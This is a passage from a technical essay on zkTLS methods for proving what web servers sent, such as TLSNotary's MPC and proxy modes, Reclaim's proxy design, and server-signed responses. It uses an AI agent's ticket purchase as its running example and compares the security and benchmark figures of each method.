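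DECO's verifier checked the site's certificate during the handshake. In TLSNotary's MPC mode, the verifier can skip that check, because it receives the server's one-time public key but not the certificate, and the key alone doesn't identify the site. Someone who later learns the site's name can check that the site signed the key, which exposes a prover that substituted a key of its own.

### Sending the request and receiving the response

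The API uses AES-GCM, so the prover and verifier encrypt the request jointly, as in DECO. The prover enters the request text and its key share into a garbled circuit, the verifier enters its own key share, and the circuit outputs the ciphertext. The two parties also compute the authentication tag jointly, and the prover sends the finished record to the API. The verifier does not see the API key in the request.

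To the site, this looks like an ordinary TLS connection from the operator's own address. However, TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that message timing may differ from a normal client's, so a site might detect notarized sessions statistically. The request should also include two headers asking the site not to compress its response and to close the connection afterwards.

The response arrives encrypted with a key that neither party has in full. Decrypting it jointly would take about as much work per block as encrypting the request. With deferred decryption, the prover first collects the complete encrypted response and gives the verifier the records and their tags. The verifier then releases its key share, and the prover decrypts the response alone. As in the original TLSNotary, the operator gets the key too late to change the price.

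Deferring decryption until the connection closes suits an agent that sends a single request. An agent that must read a list of flights before requesting a fare has to either decrypt the list jointly while the connection is open or start a second session and repeat the preparation.

### Checking the prover's work

The verifier still has reason to distrust the results, because the prover built the circuits and could have garbled one to give a wrong answer or leak part of the verifier's key share.

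Older ways of ruling this out made every joint computation take much more work. TLSNotary's developers exploited the fact that the verifier's share only has to stay secret until the session ends. The verifier can then reveal it, and the prover must prove that the earlier results were correct. A prover that made a circuit leak *k* bits escapes detection with probability 1 in 2^*k*, which is no better than its chance of guessing those bits. *Lightweight Authentication of Web Data via Garble-Then-Prove*, by Xie, Yang and colleagues, likewise avoids DECO's heavy protection of every joint step by garbling first and proving afterwards.

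At first, TLSNotary's proofs also used garbled circuits. In version alpha.8, the developers replaced them with QuickSilver, a zero-knowledge proof system in which prover and verifier exchange messages. TLSNotary (2025) reported that the change reduced the data sent and the sensitivity to network delay.

In QuickSilver, the verifier holds a secret number Δ. For each bit *w* in the prover's computation, the prover gets a random tag *M* and the verifier gets a matching key *K*, so that

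*K* = *M* + *w*·Δ

To pass off a 0 as a 1, the prover would need to subtract Δ from its tag, and it doesn't know Δ. Both parties can add their values for two bits without communicating, which takes care of XOR gates. For an AND gate with inputs *a* and *b* and claimed output *c*, the verifier computes the left side of this equation:

*K*_a·*K*_b − *K*_c·Δ = *M*_a·*M*_b + (*w*_a·*M*_b + *w*_b·*M*_a − *M*_c)·Δ + (*w*_a·*w*_b − *w*_c)·Δ²

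If the claimed output is correct, the last term is zero. The prover knows everything on the right except Δ, so it can send the two remaining coefficients for the verifier to check. In practice, the prover combines the checks for all the gates into one and adds random values to hide its data.

QuickSilver needs about one bit of communication per AND gate, whereas the usual garbling method needs 32 bytes. This difference explains why TLSNotary's FAQ estimates 10 MB of communication for each KB sent but only 40 KB for each KB received, on top of about 25 MB per session. The parties must garble AES for the request, but with deferred decryption they only have to prove AES for the response.

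### The attestation

If the customer's software acted as verifier, the operator now reveals the fare to it and uses QuickSilver to prove that the fare matches the encrypted response. If a notary acted as verifier, the operator instead commits to the text, and the notary signs an attestation that the customer can check later.

The attestation has a body and a signed header. According to TLSNotary's code documentation, *Module tlsn_core::attestation*, the header holds an identifier, the protocol version and a Merkle root of the body. A Merkle root is the top hash in a tree of hashes, and it lets someone reveal one entry and prove that it belongs to the tree without revealing the others. The body holds facts about the transcript and the data for checking the server's identity.

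In the ticket dispute, the operator would give the customer the signed header, the site's name and certificate data, and the parts of the transcript it wants to reveal, which might include the route, passenger type and fare but not the API key. TLSNotary's developers call this package a presentation. The customer's software first checks the notary's signature, then checks that the revealed text and server data match the commitments, and finally checks that the certificate belongs to the ticket site. It parses the text only after these checks.

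TLSNotary's *Verification* blacks out text that the operator chose not to reveal, so the customer can at least see that something is missing. As with DECO, the customer's software still has to require enough of the surrounding structure to tell an adult's fare from a child's.

### Why the proof convinces only the verifier

Only the verifier who took part knows that it kept its key share secret until the operator had handed over the records. If the verifier had given the operator its share at the start, the operator would have held the full key, as in an ordinary TLS session, and could have forged any response and produced a transcript that looked genuine. Cryptographers call such a proof designated-verifier because it convinces only the party it was made for. According to TLSNotary, every current zkTLS protocol has this property.

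QuickSilver's proofs have the same limit, since anyone who knows Δ can produce valid tags for false data. Replacing them with zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can check would not solve the problem, because those could show that a text matches certain encrypted records, but not that the operator lacked the full key when it produced those records.

For the same reason, nobody can add a witness after the session. By then the operator has both shares, so a notary shown the saved records could not tell the ticket site's response from one the operator had encrypted.

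By signing, the notary therefore states that it took part in a TLS session, kept its share secret until the operator had committed to the records, and received these commitments. In MPC mode the signature doesn't identify the site the operator contacted, which the customer's software works out later from the certificate. The customer can check mathematically that the revealed fare matches the commitments, but has to trust the notary for the rest.

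For agents, it matters a great deal who chooses the notary. VET, a proposal by Grigor and colleagues that uses notarized sessions to check agents, assumes an honest-but-curious notary, which follows the protocol but may try to read the data. The design hides the text from the notary but depends on the notary following the protocol. If the agent's operator also runs the notary, the customer must again trust the operator.

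### Reducing trust in the notary

The most thorough solution is for the customer to run the verifier. The customer's software then has to be online whenever the agent makes a request, and the result will not convince a court or the ticket company. That may be enough for a company checking an agent it has hired, but not for a dispute that comes up a month later.

Another option, as with DECO's oracles, is to accept a result only if, say, three out of five independent notaries attest to it. However, each notary attests to its own session, so the operator has to repeat the request and the joint computation for each one. That works for looking up a fare, unless the fare changes between sessions, but an agent can't buy the same ticket five times to collect five attestations.

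Splitting one notary's work among several machines would avoid the repetition, because no single machine could sign or leak the key share alone. TACEO, a company working on this idea, argues that a lone notary can also refuse some users or halt the system by going offline. TLSNotary's developers agree that a jointly run notary would be stronger but say it is not yet practical.

Some projects have notaries deposit money that they lose if they cheat. TLSNotary's developers don't offer this, but they cite Opacity Labs as a company that does. The deposit only deters cheating if someone can show that the notary lied, which is hard when a fabricated session looks the same as a real one. A second notary's conflicting result would be evidence, but two honest notaries could also get different results if, for example, a price changed between their sessions.

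The remaining option is to run the notary's program in an enclave. Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money for cryptocurrency, used to check payments with a proxy-based form of zkTLS and held the only signing key. One compromised operator could therefore have approved a payment that never happened. Peer has since moved the whole check into an Amazon enclave. This makes such a forgery much harder, but the enclave now reads the user's login token and the full response. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) proposes putting only the verifier in the enclave. Amazon's hardware would then protect the signing key, and the user's data would stay on the user's device.

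The developers admit that they are not neutral about Peer's decision, but their proposal does address the notary's weak point. As with Town Crier, though, customers need published source code that matches the hash in the enclave's attestation. They must also trust Amazon, which holds the attestation's root keys.

### What the notary learns

According to the FAQ, a general-purpose notary in MPC mode sees the time of the session, the lengths of the requests and responses, the number of round trips and the cipher suite. It also sees the encrypted data, but not its content, and doesn't learn which server the prover contacted. For one ticket purchase, this reveals little more than that the operator made a short request at a certain time and received a short response.

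An honest notary's timestamp is useful to the customer because the operator can't change it. If the site changed its price between two requests, the notary's record could show which response the agent had when it bought the ticket.

The prover depends on the MPC software to keep everything else hidden. TLS still protects the session from outsiders, but the verifier is part of the TLS client, so only the MPC protocols protect the prover from the verifier, according to TLSNotary's documentation. A flaw in them could expose the operator's API key, so even an honest operator has reason to care about the quality of the code.

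### Where the time goes

The 30 MB upload takes most of the time on a slow connection. The prover and verifier also exchange messages in about 40 rounds, so each extra millisecond of network delay adds about 40 milliseconds to the total.

The developers published benchmarks in August 2025 and again in January 2026. TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* (2026) gives total times for a 1 KB request and a 2 KB response on a rented Amazon server with 16 virtual processors. On 3 March the developers corrected the figures after finding a reporting error in their test software. "Native" means a program running directly on the machine, and "browser" means the same code compiled to run in a web browser. I calculated the last column, which shows how long 30 MB would take to upload at the stated speed.

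| Connection | Speed and latency | Native | Browser | 30 MB upload alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | 20 Mbps, 20 ms | 14.9 s | 17.0 s | 12 s |
| Mobile 5G | 30 Mbps, 30 ms | 10.8 s | 12.9 s | 8 s |
| Fibre | 100 Mbps, 15 ms | 4.0 s | 6.2 s | 2.4 s |

These times were 8 to 16 percent shorter than those of the previous version. A faster processor would not help much on the cable connection, where the upload takes about four-fifths of the time. In May 2026 the developers tested a newer build on a faster desktop machine and measured 14.5 seconds on cable and 3.6 on fibre. Both the code and the machine had changed, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

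The May tests also varied one condition at a time. With a latency of 25 milliseconds, uploading the garbled circuits took about 52 seconds at 5 Mbps and about 1 second at 1 Gbps. At 100 Mbps with a round trip of 200 milliseconds, typical of a connection between continents, the session took 13.3 seconds. Forty rounds of communication account for about 8 of those seconds. An agent running in a data centre near its notary would avoid most of both delays, unlike one on someone's laptop.

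The upload happens before the prover contacts the site, so a slow connection won't necessarily make the site time out. Rounds that happen while the site is waiting are more of a problem, so the developers especially try to shorten that phase.

Larger responses add to the total. In the August 2025 tests, a session with a 2 KB request and a 10 KB response took about 5 seconds natively and 10 in a browser, over a 200 Mbps connection with 10 milliseconds of latency. Browsers are slower because browser code can't use the processor's built-in AES instructions.

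All these figures come from the project itself. The test software is public, so anyone can repeat the measurements.

### Revealing a whole response

The work grows with response size because the prover must prove, block by block, that the revealed text matches the encrypted records. A prover willing to reveal the entire response can skip this work by giving the verifier the key for the server's records, which the verifier then decrypts itself. TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026) explains that the software has done this automatically since version alpha.13.

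DECO had to stop provers from opening AES-GCM records with a false key. TLSNotary's software prevents this by always requiring a zero-knowledge proof that the key came from the recorded handshake. The request stays private because TLS encrypts it with a different key.

The rule applies to each direction of traffic as a whole. To hide even one byte of the response, such as a character in a session cookie, the prover has to use the slower proof for everything it reveals. A notary that received the key could read the whole response, so an operator can't use this shortcut with a notary that must not see it.

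The developers measured the effect on a simulated cable connection with a 1 KB request, part of which stayed hidden. The proving phase took about 0.3 seconds for a fully revealed response of any size between 1 and 51 KB. With one byte of the response hidden, it grew from 0.3 seconds at 1 KB to about 3 seconds at 51 KB. Total time in MPC mode stayed at about 14.5 seconds with the shortcut and reached 17.4 seconds without it. The shortcut therefore makes long responses almost as fast as short ones, but it doesn't shorten the 13 seconds of preparation.

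### Status in late 2026

TLSNotary supports only TLS 1.2. One answer in its FAQ says TLS 1.3 is on the roadmap, and another says there are no immediate plans for it. As of May 2026, PSE's roadmap listed the work as paused. The FAQ describes TLS 1.2 as almost universally deployed, so most sites should still work, but an agent can't notarize a session with a site that accepts only TLS 1.3.

Researchers have shown that this approach can in principle work with TLS 1.3. *Commitments and zero-knowledge attestations over TLS 1.3* describes DiStefano, a protocol of the same family from the company behind the Brave browser. *Ticket to Hide* (Little, Roche and Varia, 2026) goes further with a TLS 1.3 protocol that hides the site among a public list of possible ones and also works with key exchange designed to resist quantum computers. With 100 sites on the list, the implementation took less than 3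 seconds over a long-distance connection, about 3.5 times as long as an ordinary TLS 1.3 exchange. The paper is a preprint, and the researchers ran the measurements themselves.

PSE planned to release version 1.0 of TLSNotary, the first meant for production use, in the second half of 2026. It was also using AI tools to help with an internal security review. The project's README in 2024 included a warning that the software ["should not be used in production"](#), and the warning was still in a developer's copy of the code in May 2026. As of mid-November, TLSNotary's blog had no announcement of version 1.0 or of alpha.15, the next test release, and its newest post was from 23 June.

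## 2023 to 2026: the verifier as a proxy between client and server

Most of the work in MPC mode goes into keeping the whole session key from the prover until the response has arrived. In a proxy design, the prover has the key from the start, but the verifier forwards the encrypted traffic between prover and server and keeps a copy, so the prover can't replace the server's records with its own. If the ticket site sends a fare of 412 dollars, the prover can still encrypt a false record with a fare of 142 dollars, but the verifier already has the genuine one.

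The operator runs an ordinary TLS client in this arrangement, so its agent can read a list of flights and then ask for a fare in the same session. The verifier has no key, so it can't read either message. Afterwards the operator has to prove what the recorded ciphertext contains, and developers have disagreed about how much that proof must cover.

### From DECO's variant to Reclaim

In an appendix to the DECO paper, Zhang and colleagues had already sketched a version with the verifier as a proxy. The prover and verifier still ran the handshake together. The prover then committed to its share of the key, received the complete key and continued the session alone while the verifier recorded the traffic. This removed the need for joint computation on each request.

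Reclaim Protocol, a company whose software lets people prove facts from their online accounts, also dropped the joint handshake. *The zk in zkTLS* (Malolan, 2024) dates its implementation to 2022. The user's device opens a normal TLS connection through a proxy, which Reclaim calls an attestor. The attestor vouches for the encrypted messages it saw and which side sent each one. The user then proves in zero knowledge that they know a key that decrypts the recorded response to the revealed text.

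That proof doesn't establish that the key came from the handshake. Malolan considered it sufficient, reasoning that nobody can in practice find another key that decrypts a given response to anything but gibberish. Whether that is true depends on how much of the response the user reveals and whether the user can influence what the server sends.

### Two keys for one record

AES-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305, the ciphers that protect nearly all TLS traffic, encrypt text by combining it bit by bit with a stream of random-looking bytes. The stream depends on the key and on the nonce, a value that the sender uses only once. Decrypting the same ciphertext with a different key therefore produces a different text.

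Nearly all of those other texts are noise, but a short piece of noise can happen to be useful. If the operator only has to reveal three characters of the response, it could try false keys until one turned those three bytes into 142. This would take about 17 million attempts on average, which a computer can do in seconds.

An AES-GCM authentication tag doesn't prevent this because it doesn't tie a record to one key, which is why DECO made the prover commit to its key share. Reclaim's proof doesn't check the tag. zkSecurity's *Audit of Reclaim Protocol's ChaCha20 Circuit* (2023) describes this omission as deliberate, since the attestor sees the ciphertext for itself.

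Reclaim relies on known text instead. Reclaim Protocol's *Infeasibility of Fake Key Reveal attacks* requires the user to disclose at least 16 bytes that the attestor can predict. To prove a bank balance, the user might reveal `account number: ***; balance: 1000`, hiding the account number. A false key would have to produce all the expected characters in the right places, and finding a key that matches 16 given bytes takes about 2^128 attempts.

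Kutsenok (2025), in *Unpacking a Theoretical Attack on Reclaim Protocol*, estimated that all the world's computers together would need about 10^48 years to try every possible 256-bit key. An attacker would only need to try enough keys to match 128 bits. At his assumed speed of 10^21 attempts per second, that would take about 11 billion years, so the attack would still be impractical.

However, the argument holds only if the same key must decrypt both the known text and the price. Kutsenok writes that Reclaim proves each AES block separately, and he doesn't describe a check that all the proofs use the same key. Without such a check, known text protects only the data in the same proof.

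Reclaim also argues that the user doesn't control the server's ciphertext, so the published attacks on AES-GCM don't apply. That holds for data the user can't influence, such as a share price, but many websites return text that their users wrote.

### When forwarding is enough

Luo, Jia and colleagues examine both problems formally in *Proxying Is Enough* (2025). They assume that the server is honest and that the verifier really is connected to it. They ask when a verifier that only forwards and records traffic can trust a key the prover shows it, without a proof of where the key came from.

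Luo and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary data, forwarding is secure if and only if the cipher has key commitment, meaning that nobody can construct a ciphertext that two different keys both open as valid. Neither of the main TLS ciphers has this property.

Their counterexample relies on the prover knowing the session key as soon as the handshake ends, before the server has sent any data. If the prover can also change what the server stores, through a second connection that bypasses the verifier, it can choose text that produces a specially made record. The server sends that record honestly and the verifier logs it correctly, but the prover then opens it with a false key to show a different message. Luo and colleagues compare this to an earlier attack on Facebook Messenger, which used the same weakness.

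This takes a server that returns the chosen data with little around it. A web page doesn't fit that description, because every HTTP response starts with a header. In the common arrangement, the header begins with a status code and a date:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Date: Sat, 30 Dec 2023 18:52:39 GMT
```

Those two lines take up 54 bytes, and the prover has little influence over them. There are 63 possible status codes and, if the verifier accepts dates within one hour, 3,600 possible times, so the response can start in only 226,800 ways. Luo and colleagues call such an opening variable padding. A false key would have to turn the start of the record into another permitted opening and also give the prover the message it wants.

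They prove that the chance of finding a suitable pair of keys is at most about

*q*²·|*S*|² / 2^(*λ* − 2*v* + 1)

where *q* is the number of times the attacker runs the cipher, |*S*| is the number of permitted openings, *λ* is their length in bits and *v* is the length of the nonce, which is 96 bits. For their numerical example they use 56 bytes of padding and get *q*²/2^221. With the 54 bytes of the header above, the limit is about *q*²/2^205. Even an attacker who ran the cipher 2^80 times would have less than one chance in 2^45.

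The theorem needs a long known passage. With only 16 bytes, its formula gives a value above 1, which rules nothing out. Reclaim's 16-byte rule therefore depends on the simpler argument that the user can't influence those bytes.

Reclaim Protocol's blog post *Proxying Is Enough*, named after the paper, explains how the company applies the paper's result. The company accepts only responses with status code 200 and a date from the last ten minutes, which leaves 600 possible openings for the response. It also makes the user reveal the request's HTTP version, connection header and web address, which total at least 41 characters. The post concludes that the paper ends the debate over whether proxying is secure enough, but the paper assumes that nobody can interfere with the verifier's connection to the server. A known header also doesn't protect a price further down the page unless the same key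 has to decrypt both.

### Why the choice of cipher matters without padding

Some services exchange messages without a predictable header. Luo and colleagues ask whether forwarding can still be secure for these services if the prover can't change the response after the session begins. For example, a user can't change their age to suit a session key, and an operator normally can't change a share price.

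The prover then has to find another key and nonce that open, with a valid tag, a record it didn't design. Context unforgeability is a cipher's resistance to this attack, where "context" means the key and nonce. ChaCha20-Poly1305 has this property, and AES-GCM does not.

The reason is how the two ciphers make their tags. As in DECO's formula, an AES-GCM tag combines a polynomial, which anyone with the key can compute, with the AES encryption of the nonce. Anyone who knows the key can also reverse AES, so an attacker can use a false key and the recorded tag to calculate which nonce would make the tag valid. AES-GCM's format fixes 32 bits of that nonce, so only about one false key in 4.3 billion works, but an ordinary computer can search that many.

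A ChaCha20-Poly1305 tag also combines a polynomial with a secret number, but that number comes from the ChaCha20 function, which nobody can run backwards. The attacker can only guess a key and nonce and check whether the tag matches, and each guess has a 1 in 2^128 chance of success.

If the prover didn't influence an AES-GCM record, decrypting it with the false key still usually produces noise. This matters when the verifier's condition is loose enough for noise to meet it, as with the three-character price. The padding result, which covers both ciphers, is more relevant to an agent reading ordinary web pages and APIs over HTTPS.

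Luo and colleagues estimate that leaving out the proof or joint computation that secures the key saves about 90 percent of the running time when the prover can reveal the whole response, and about 60 percent when it can't. They used measurements from other papers because most of the competing code wasn't public. ORIGO, a proxy system that proves the origin of the key with short proofs anyone can check, took about 24 seconds for the key-related work, including preparation, and about 11 seconds for the response.

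### Proving where the key came from

TLSNotary announced its own proxy mode in April 2026 and chose to keep the proof of the key's origin. It avoids much of the overhead by using QuickSilver, the interactive proof system it already used in MPC mode. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* divides the work into preparation, the TLS session and verification.

In the ticket purchase, the operator and the customer's verifier first prepare the zero-knowledge proofs without using garbled circuits. The operator then connects to the ticket API through the verifier, completes a normal TLS 1.2 handshake, sends its request and reads the fare. The operator keeps the master secret, from which TLS 1.2 derives the session keys, and the verifier keeps all the encrypted traffic.

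After the session, the operator enters the master secret into a zero-knowledge computation as its private input. The public inputs are the client's and server's random values and hashes of the handshake messages, which the verifier recorded. The computation derives the session keys, which stay hidden, and two check values for the messages that end the handshake.

Those messages, called Finished messages, are sent by both client and server, encrypted with the new session keys, to confirm that they agree on the handshake. Each contains a short value calculated from the master secret and all the earlier handshake messages. The proof decrypts the two recorded Finished messages with the derived keys and compares their contents with the expected values. If the operator had used any other master secret, the keys and values would be different and the comparison would fail.

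The last check is on the fare itself. TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode* describes how the operator proves the value *h* in DECO's formula, which is the encryption of an all-zero block under the server's key. The verifier uses *h* to recompute the tag on every data record the server sent, then compares these tags with the ones it recorded. Knowing *h* could help someone forge tags, but the verifier gains nothing from it because the session is over by then. The operator can now reveal the fare and hide the rest, as in MPC mode.

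This answers the second-key objection because the operator can no longer choose the key. The key must be derived from a master secret that fits the handshake the verifier saw, and the same key applies to the whole response. The tags alone would not be enough, since a false key can also satisfy an AES-GCM tag. With the key fixed this way, the verifier doesn't need a predictable header or 16 known bytes to rule out false keys.

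Primus, a company that sells zkTLS tools, made the same choice. Its *Overview of zkTLS* criticises extra padding as limiting and says that QuickSilver, which the Primus team developed, makes it efficient to prove how the keys were derived. The overview gives no measurements for this vendor claim, but TLSNotary's figures support it to some extent. TLSNotary's complete proxy sessions, including the proof of key derivation, took between 1.0 and 2.0 seconds on the three simulated connections in the table below. These times weaken the case for omitting the proof, although a QuickSilver proof, unlike ORIGO's, convinces only the verifier that took part.

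The announcement promised proxy mode in TLSNotary's next test release, which the project had not announced by mid-November.

### The right address but the wrong site

A genuine session and key can still mislead the customer if the session was with a different website. The security firm Zellic found this problem in Reclaim's code during a review from 27 February to 21 March 2024. *Reclaim Protocol* (Cho, Lee and Papurt, 2024) reported 19 findings, four of them critical, and Zellic's *Assessment Results* noted that the code was already in use.

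Zellic's *Claim spoofing via lack of SNI/host validation* describes a critical finding that arises from the way many websites share infrastructure. Companies such as Cloudflare, Fastly and Akamai operate servers that receive requests for many sites and forward each one to the right owner. The servers decide where a request belongs using two names that the client supplies. One is the server name indication (SNI) in the opening message of the TLS handshake, and the other is in the Host header of the encrypted request.

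Reclaim's software compared only the network address it had connected to with the expected site, and didn't check either name. A prover could therefore connect to the delivery company's servers as if to visit the expected site, but request a site that it controlled. To demonstrate this, the auditors produced a claim that the *New York Times* website was serving a phrase of their own. Zellic rated the severity critical and the likelihood of exploitation high, because the flaw affected most websites that use such services.

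Neither padding nor a proof of key derivation would reveal this, since the prover hasn't forged anything in the TLS session. Zellic recommended that Reclaim's software check that both names match the expected host. In *Is Reclaim Secure?* (Syed, 2025), the company states that the attestor checks the server's certificate against the expected domain. That check isn't sufficient alone, because one certificate can cover several sites. Reclaim's rules for requests also require the user to reveal the web address, including the host name.

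The customer's software should make the same checks with any of these methods. A verified price is of little use if it came from another shop that uses the same delivery network.

### The connection between verifier and server

In proxy mode the prover holds the session keys while the server is still sending data, so the cryptography doesn't stop it from forging a convincing response. The only safeguard is that the prover can't insert false records into the connection between the server and the verifier. MPC mode doesn't depend on this safeguard, because the prover can't make a valid server record until it is too late for the verifier to accept it.

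An attacker could interfere with the connection between the verifier and the server by corrupting DNS, the directory that translates site names into network addresses, or by abusing BGP, the protocol networks use to tell each other which addresses they can reach. A false BGP announcement can send traffic to the wrong place. The verifier's check of the server's certificate stops a simple impostor, but Luo and colleagues describe how a prover could get around it by taking over the connection after a genuine handshake. The prover already knows the keys, so it can write the rest of the server's messages itself. Because the certificate and keys are genuine, a proof of key derivation also succeeds.

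Malolan described the remaining attack as requiring physical access to the proxy's machine. That understates the risk, because an attacker can reroute traffic without touching the machine. Syed concedes that such attacks are possible in theory but calls them infeasible in practice. According to him, Reclaim monitors a public service that collects BGP announcements from around the world, drops the connection if it detects a suspicious change, and prompts the user to start again. Zhang and colleagues had suggested placing verifiers in different parts of the world, so that an attacker would have to intercept traffic in several places.

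Hijacking an internet route would be more trouble than it's worth over a disputed 270-dollar ticket, but it might be worthwhile for a proof that releases a large payment. TLSNotary recommends MPC mode for financial and legal evidence. The danger is also greater if the operator chooses where the verifier runs, because an operator that controls the verifier's network or DNS settings doesn't need to hijack a route.

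The customer still has to trust a verifier run by someone else, as in MPC mode. Syed says that a compromised attestor could issue false proofs, and that the only protection is to use several attestors or run one's own. The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that Reclaim is extending its system to a protocol based on enclaves.

### What the verifier and the server can see

A verifier that opens the connection knows which site it is connecting to. In MPC mode, a notary can sign without learning this, so an operator may accept the slower method to keep the notary from knowing which bank, shop or supplier its agent uses.

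The site sees the verifier's network address instead of the operator's. Many sites block data-centre addresses because bots and scrapers often use them, and a notary is likely to run in a data centre. TLSNotary mentions the common workaround of sending the traffic through a residential proxy, a service that forwards it from a household's connection. But this puts another company on the part of the route that must stay free from tampering.

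This matters less if the agent already runs in a data centre, because the site would see a data-centre address in either mode. An agent on someone's home computer loses the advantage of looking like an ordinary visitor.

Proxy mode makes deployment in browsers easier. Web pages can't open the kind of network connection that TLS normally uses, so MPC mode in a browser needs a separate relay that somebody has to run. In proxy mode, the verifier already connects to the site.

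### How much time a proxy saves

In May 2026 TLSNotary's developers compared its two modes on a desktop machine with a 16-core processor and 64 GB of memory, using simulated network connections. Each session sent a 1 KB request and received a 2 KB response. They hid one byte in each direction so that the software had to use its slower proofs instead of the shortcut for fully revealed data. The table shows averages of ten runs.

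| Connection | MPC, native | Proxy, native | MPC, browser | Proxy, browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 s | 1.6 s | 15.5 s | 2.0 s |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 s | 1.6 s | 11.4 s | 1.9 s |
| Fibre | 3.6 s | 1.0 s | 4.8 s | 1.4 s |

The native proxy version was about nine times as fast as the MPC version on cable but less than four times as fast on fibre. Most of the difference comes from uploading garbled circuits, which only MPC mode needs and which takes less time on a faster connection. With a latency of 25 milliseconds, proxy mode was 12.5 times as fast as MPC mode at 5 Mbps and 1.8 times as fast at 1 Gbps. Proxy mode's time fell from about 4 seconds to 1 over that range.

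Proxy mode's relative speed advantage also shrinks over longer distances. At 100 Mbps, it was 4.2 times as fast as MPC mode with a 10-millisecond round trip. With a 200-millisecond round trip it was 2.1 times as fast, taking 6.2 seconds compared with 13.3. It still saves more time on the slower route, because MPC mode exchanges roughly twice as many messages.

Both modes have to prove what a partly hidden response contains, which takes more work as the response gets longer. At 100 Mbps, increasing the response from 1 KB to 51 KB added 1.2 seconds in MPC mode and 1.5 seconds in proxy mode. MPC mode took 3.6 times as long as proxy mode at 1 KB, but only 2.0 times as long at 51 KB. Browsers fall further behind the native program on long responses. In proxy mode, a 51 KB response took 7.3 seconds in the browser and 2.6 seconds in the native program.

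An operator that can reveal the whole response avoids this growth. In a separate test on the simulated cable connection, TLSNotary measured about 1.6 seconds in proxy mode for any response between 1 and 51 KB. With one byte hidden, the time for the longest response rose to 4.6 seconds. Revealing the whole response makes more difference in proxy mode than in MPC mode, where the long upload takes most of the time either way.

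These measurements, again the project's own, exclude everything an application does around the proof. Peer, the payment service that moved its checks into an enclave, had been using a proxy-based system and said it switched for speed. TLSNotary reports that, according to Peer, the change cut verification from about thirty seconds to under one second.

The 1.8-fold difference applies to an agent in a data centre with a 1 Gbps connection to its verifier. Using the verifier as a proxy would save about a second per request, but the operator would have to trust the network route between verifier and server. On a home connection, the proxy would save more than ten seconds.

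## 2017 to 2026: servers and tools that sign their own responses

If the ticket site signs its response, nobody has to witness the session, because the operator doesn't have the private key needed to forge the signature. The operator can save the signed response, and the customer can check it a month later using the site's public key.

The signature also has to cover the request and the time, and the customer needs a reliable way to learn which public key belongs to the site.

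### TLS-N: signing the whole conversation

TLS-N, by Ritzdorf and colleagues, builds the signature into TLS itself. The client asks for TLS-N in its opening message, and a server that supports it agrees. After the handshake, the server hashes every record it sends or receives and combines each hash with a running hash, so it stores a single short value however long the session lasts. It also notes the start time and the order of the records.

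When the client asks for evidence, the server records the time again, hashes the running value together with both times and the session's settings, and signs the result with the private key for its TLS certificate. The customer doesn't need a new list of keys, because the certificate already ties that key to the site's name.

TLS-N starts hashing at the handshake. An earlier proposal, TLS Evidence from 2006, let the client choose when the evidence began, which allowed an operator to ask for a child's fare, start the evidence, and ask for the adult fare before the first answer arrived. The evidence would then contain a request for an adult fare followed by the child's price of 142 dollars. TLS-N uses two timestamps because with only one, taken at the end, an operator could fetch a price at noon, hold the connection open and obtain evidence dated 12:05.

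To let the operator hide its API key, the server divides each record into small chunks, 16 bytes long in most of the tests. It hashes each chunk with its own salt and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. The operator later reveals most chunks with their salts and gives only the hashes for the rest, so the server doesn't need to know in advance what the operator will hide. TLS-N derives the salts from one secret in a branching pattern, which lets the operator release the salts for a long run of chunks by sending a single value.

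The customer can see the position and length of each gap, but a gap that seems to hold a password could hold a second request. For protocols with long hidden fields, Ritzdorf and colleagues therefore suggest adding a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden text has the expected form. DECO's prover similarly shows that a hidden API key contains no extra parameters.

Most of the server's work goes into hiding small pieces. In one test, the server spent 283 milliseconds processing a 550 KB Google search session divided into 16-byte chunks. It spent 11 milliseconds on a 585 KB session that archived a Wikipedia page, with each record as a single chunk. The final signature took about 0.4 milliseconds in both cases, and the signed evidence was 84 bytes.

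A proposal on a standards mailing list would have added even less overhead by linking the authentication tags that TLS already computes and signing only the last one. Ritzdorf and colleagues explain that this fails because the client would have to reveal the session keys to let anyone check the tags, and someone who knows the keys can construct different records with the same tags.

TLS-N needs new software on both the client and the server. The researchers modified Mozilla's TLS library and an Apache web server module, and planned to propose the extension as an internet standard. They argued against signing in the application because each protocol would need its own scheme and the application would need access to the private key. Browser makers and tool developers have nevertheless signed in the application.

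### Signed HTTP Exchanges: a signature that lasts a week

Google wanted signatures for a different reason. Its search engine could show a page faster by loading a copy from Google's servers, but the browser's address bar would then show Google's address instead of the publisher's. With a signed copy, the browser could safely show the publisher's address no matter who delivered the page.

*Signed HTTP Exchanges* (Yasskin, 2020) sets out the format, in which the publisher signs the page's address, the status code and the response headers. One header contains a hash of the body, so the browser can also detect changes to the body. Browsers reject signatures that have expired or are valid for more than seven days. Yasskin chose this short limit so that browsers would soon stop trusting pages that have security flaws or were signed with certificates that have since been revoked.

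This suits a news article better than a fare. If the ticket site signed a price of 142 dollars on Monday with a seven-day limit, the operator could save the response and present it on Wednesday, after the price had risen to 412 dollars. The signature would prove that the site published the lower price, but not that the agent received it in reply to Wednesday's request. In a dispute a month later, software that follows the rules would reject the signature as expired.

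Ueno's *Intent to Ship* (2019) announced Google's plan to support signed HTTP exchanges in Chrome. By April 2024, according to Can I use's *Signed HTTP Exchanges (SXG)*, Edge and Opera also supported the format, but Firefox and Safari did not, and Mozilla had classed it as harmful. Publishers needed a certificate that specifically allowed them to sign exchanges.

Cloudflare could create the signatures automatically for sites that used its delivery network. According to Cloudflare's *Enable Automatic Signed Exchange*, a site had to let Cloudflare manage its certificates and let browsers cache its pages for at least two minutes. Sites also had to mark any page they personalised on the server, according to Google's *Signed Exchanges launched for desktop sites*. A fare quoted to one logged-in customer doesn't fit these rules.

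Both companies have since withdrawn. Cloudflare (2026) announced in June that its support for signed exchanges had reached end of life, after it had disabled the feature in October 2025. According to Google's *Latest documentation updates*, Google Search began on 1 July 2026 to send users directly to publishers' own copies of pages in AMP, a format for fast mobile pages, and those publishers no longer need to configure signed exchanges. Chrome's underlying code still handled signed exchanges in June 2025, when Chromium's *RendererSideContentDecoding* fixed a conflict in how the browser unpacked them.

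### Signing one response by hand

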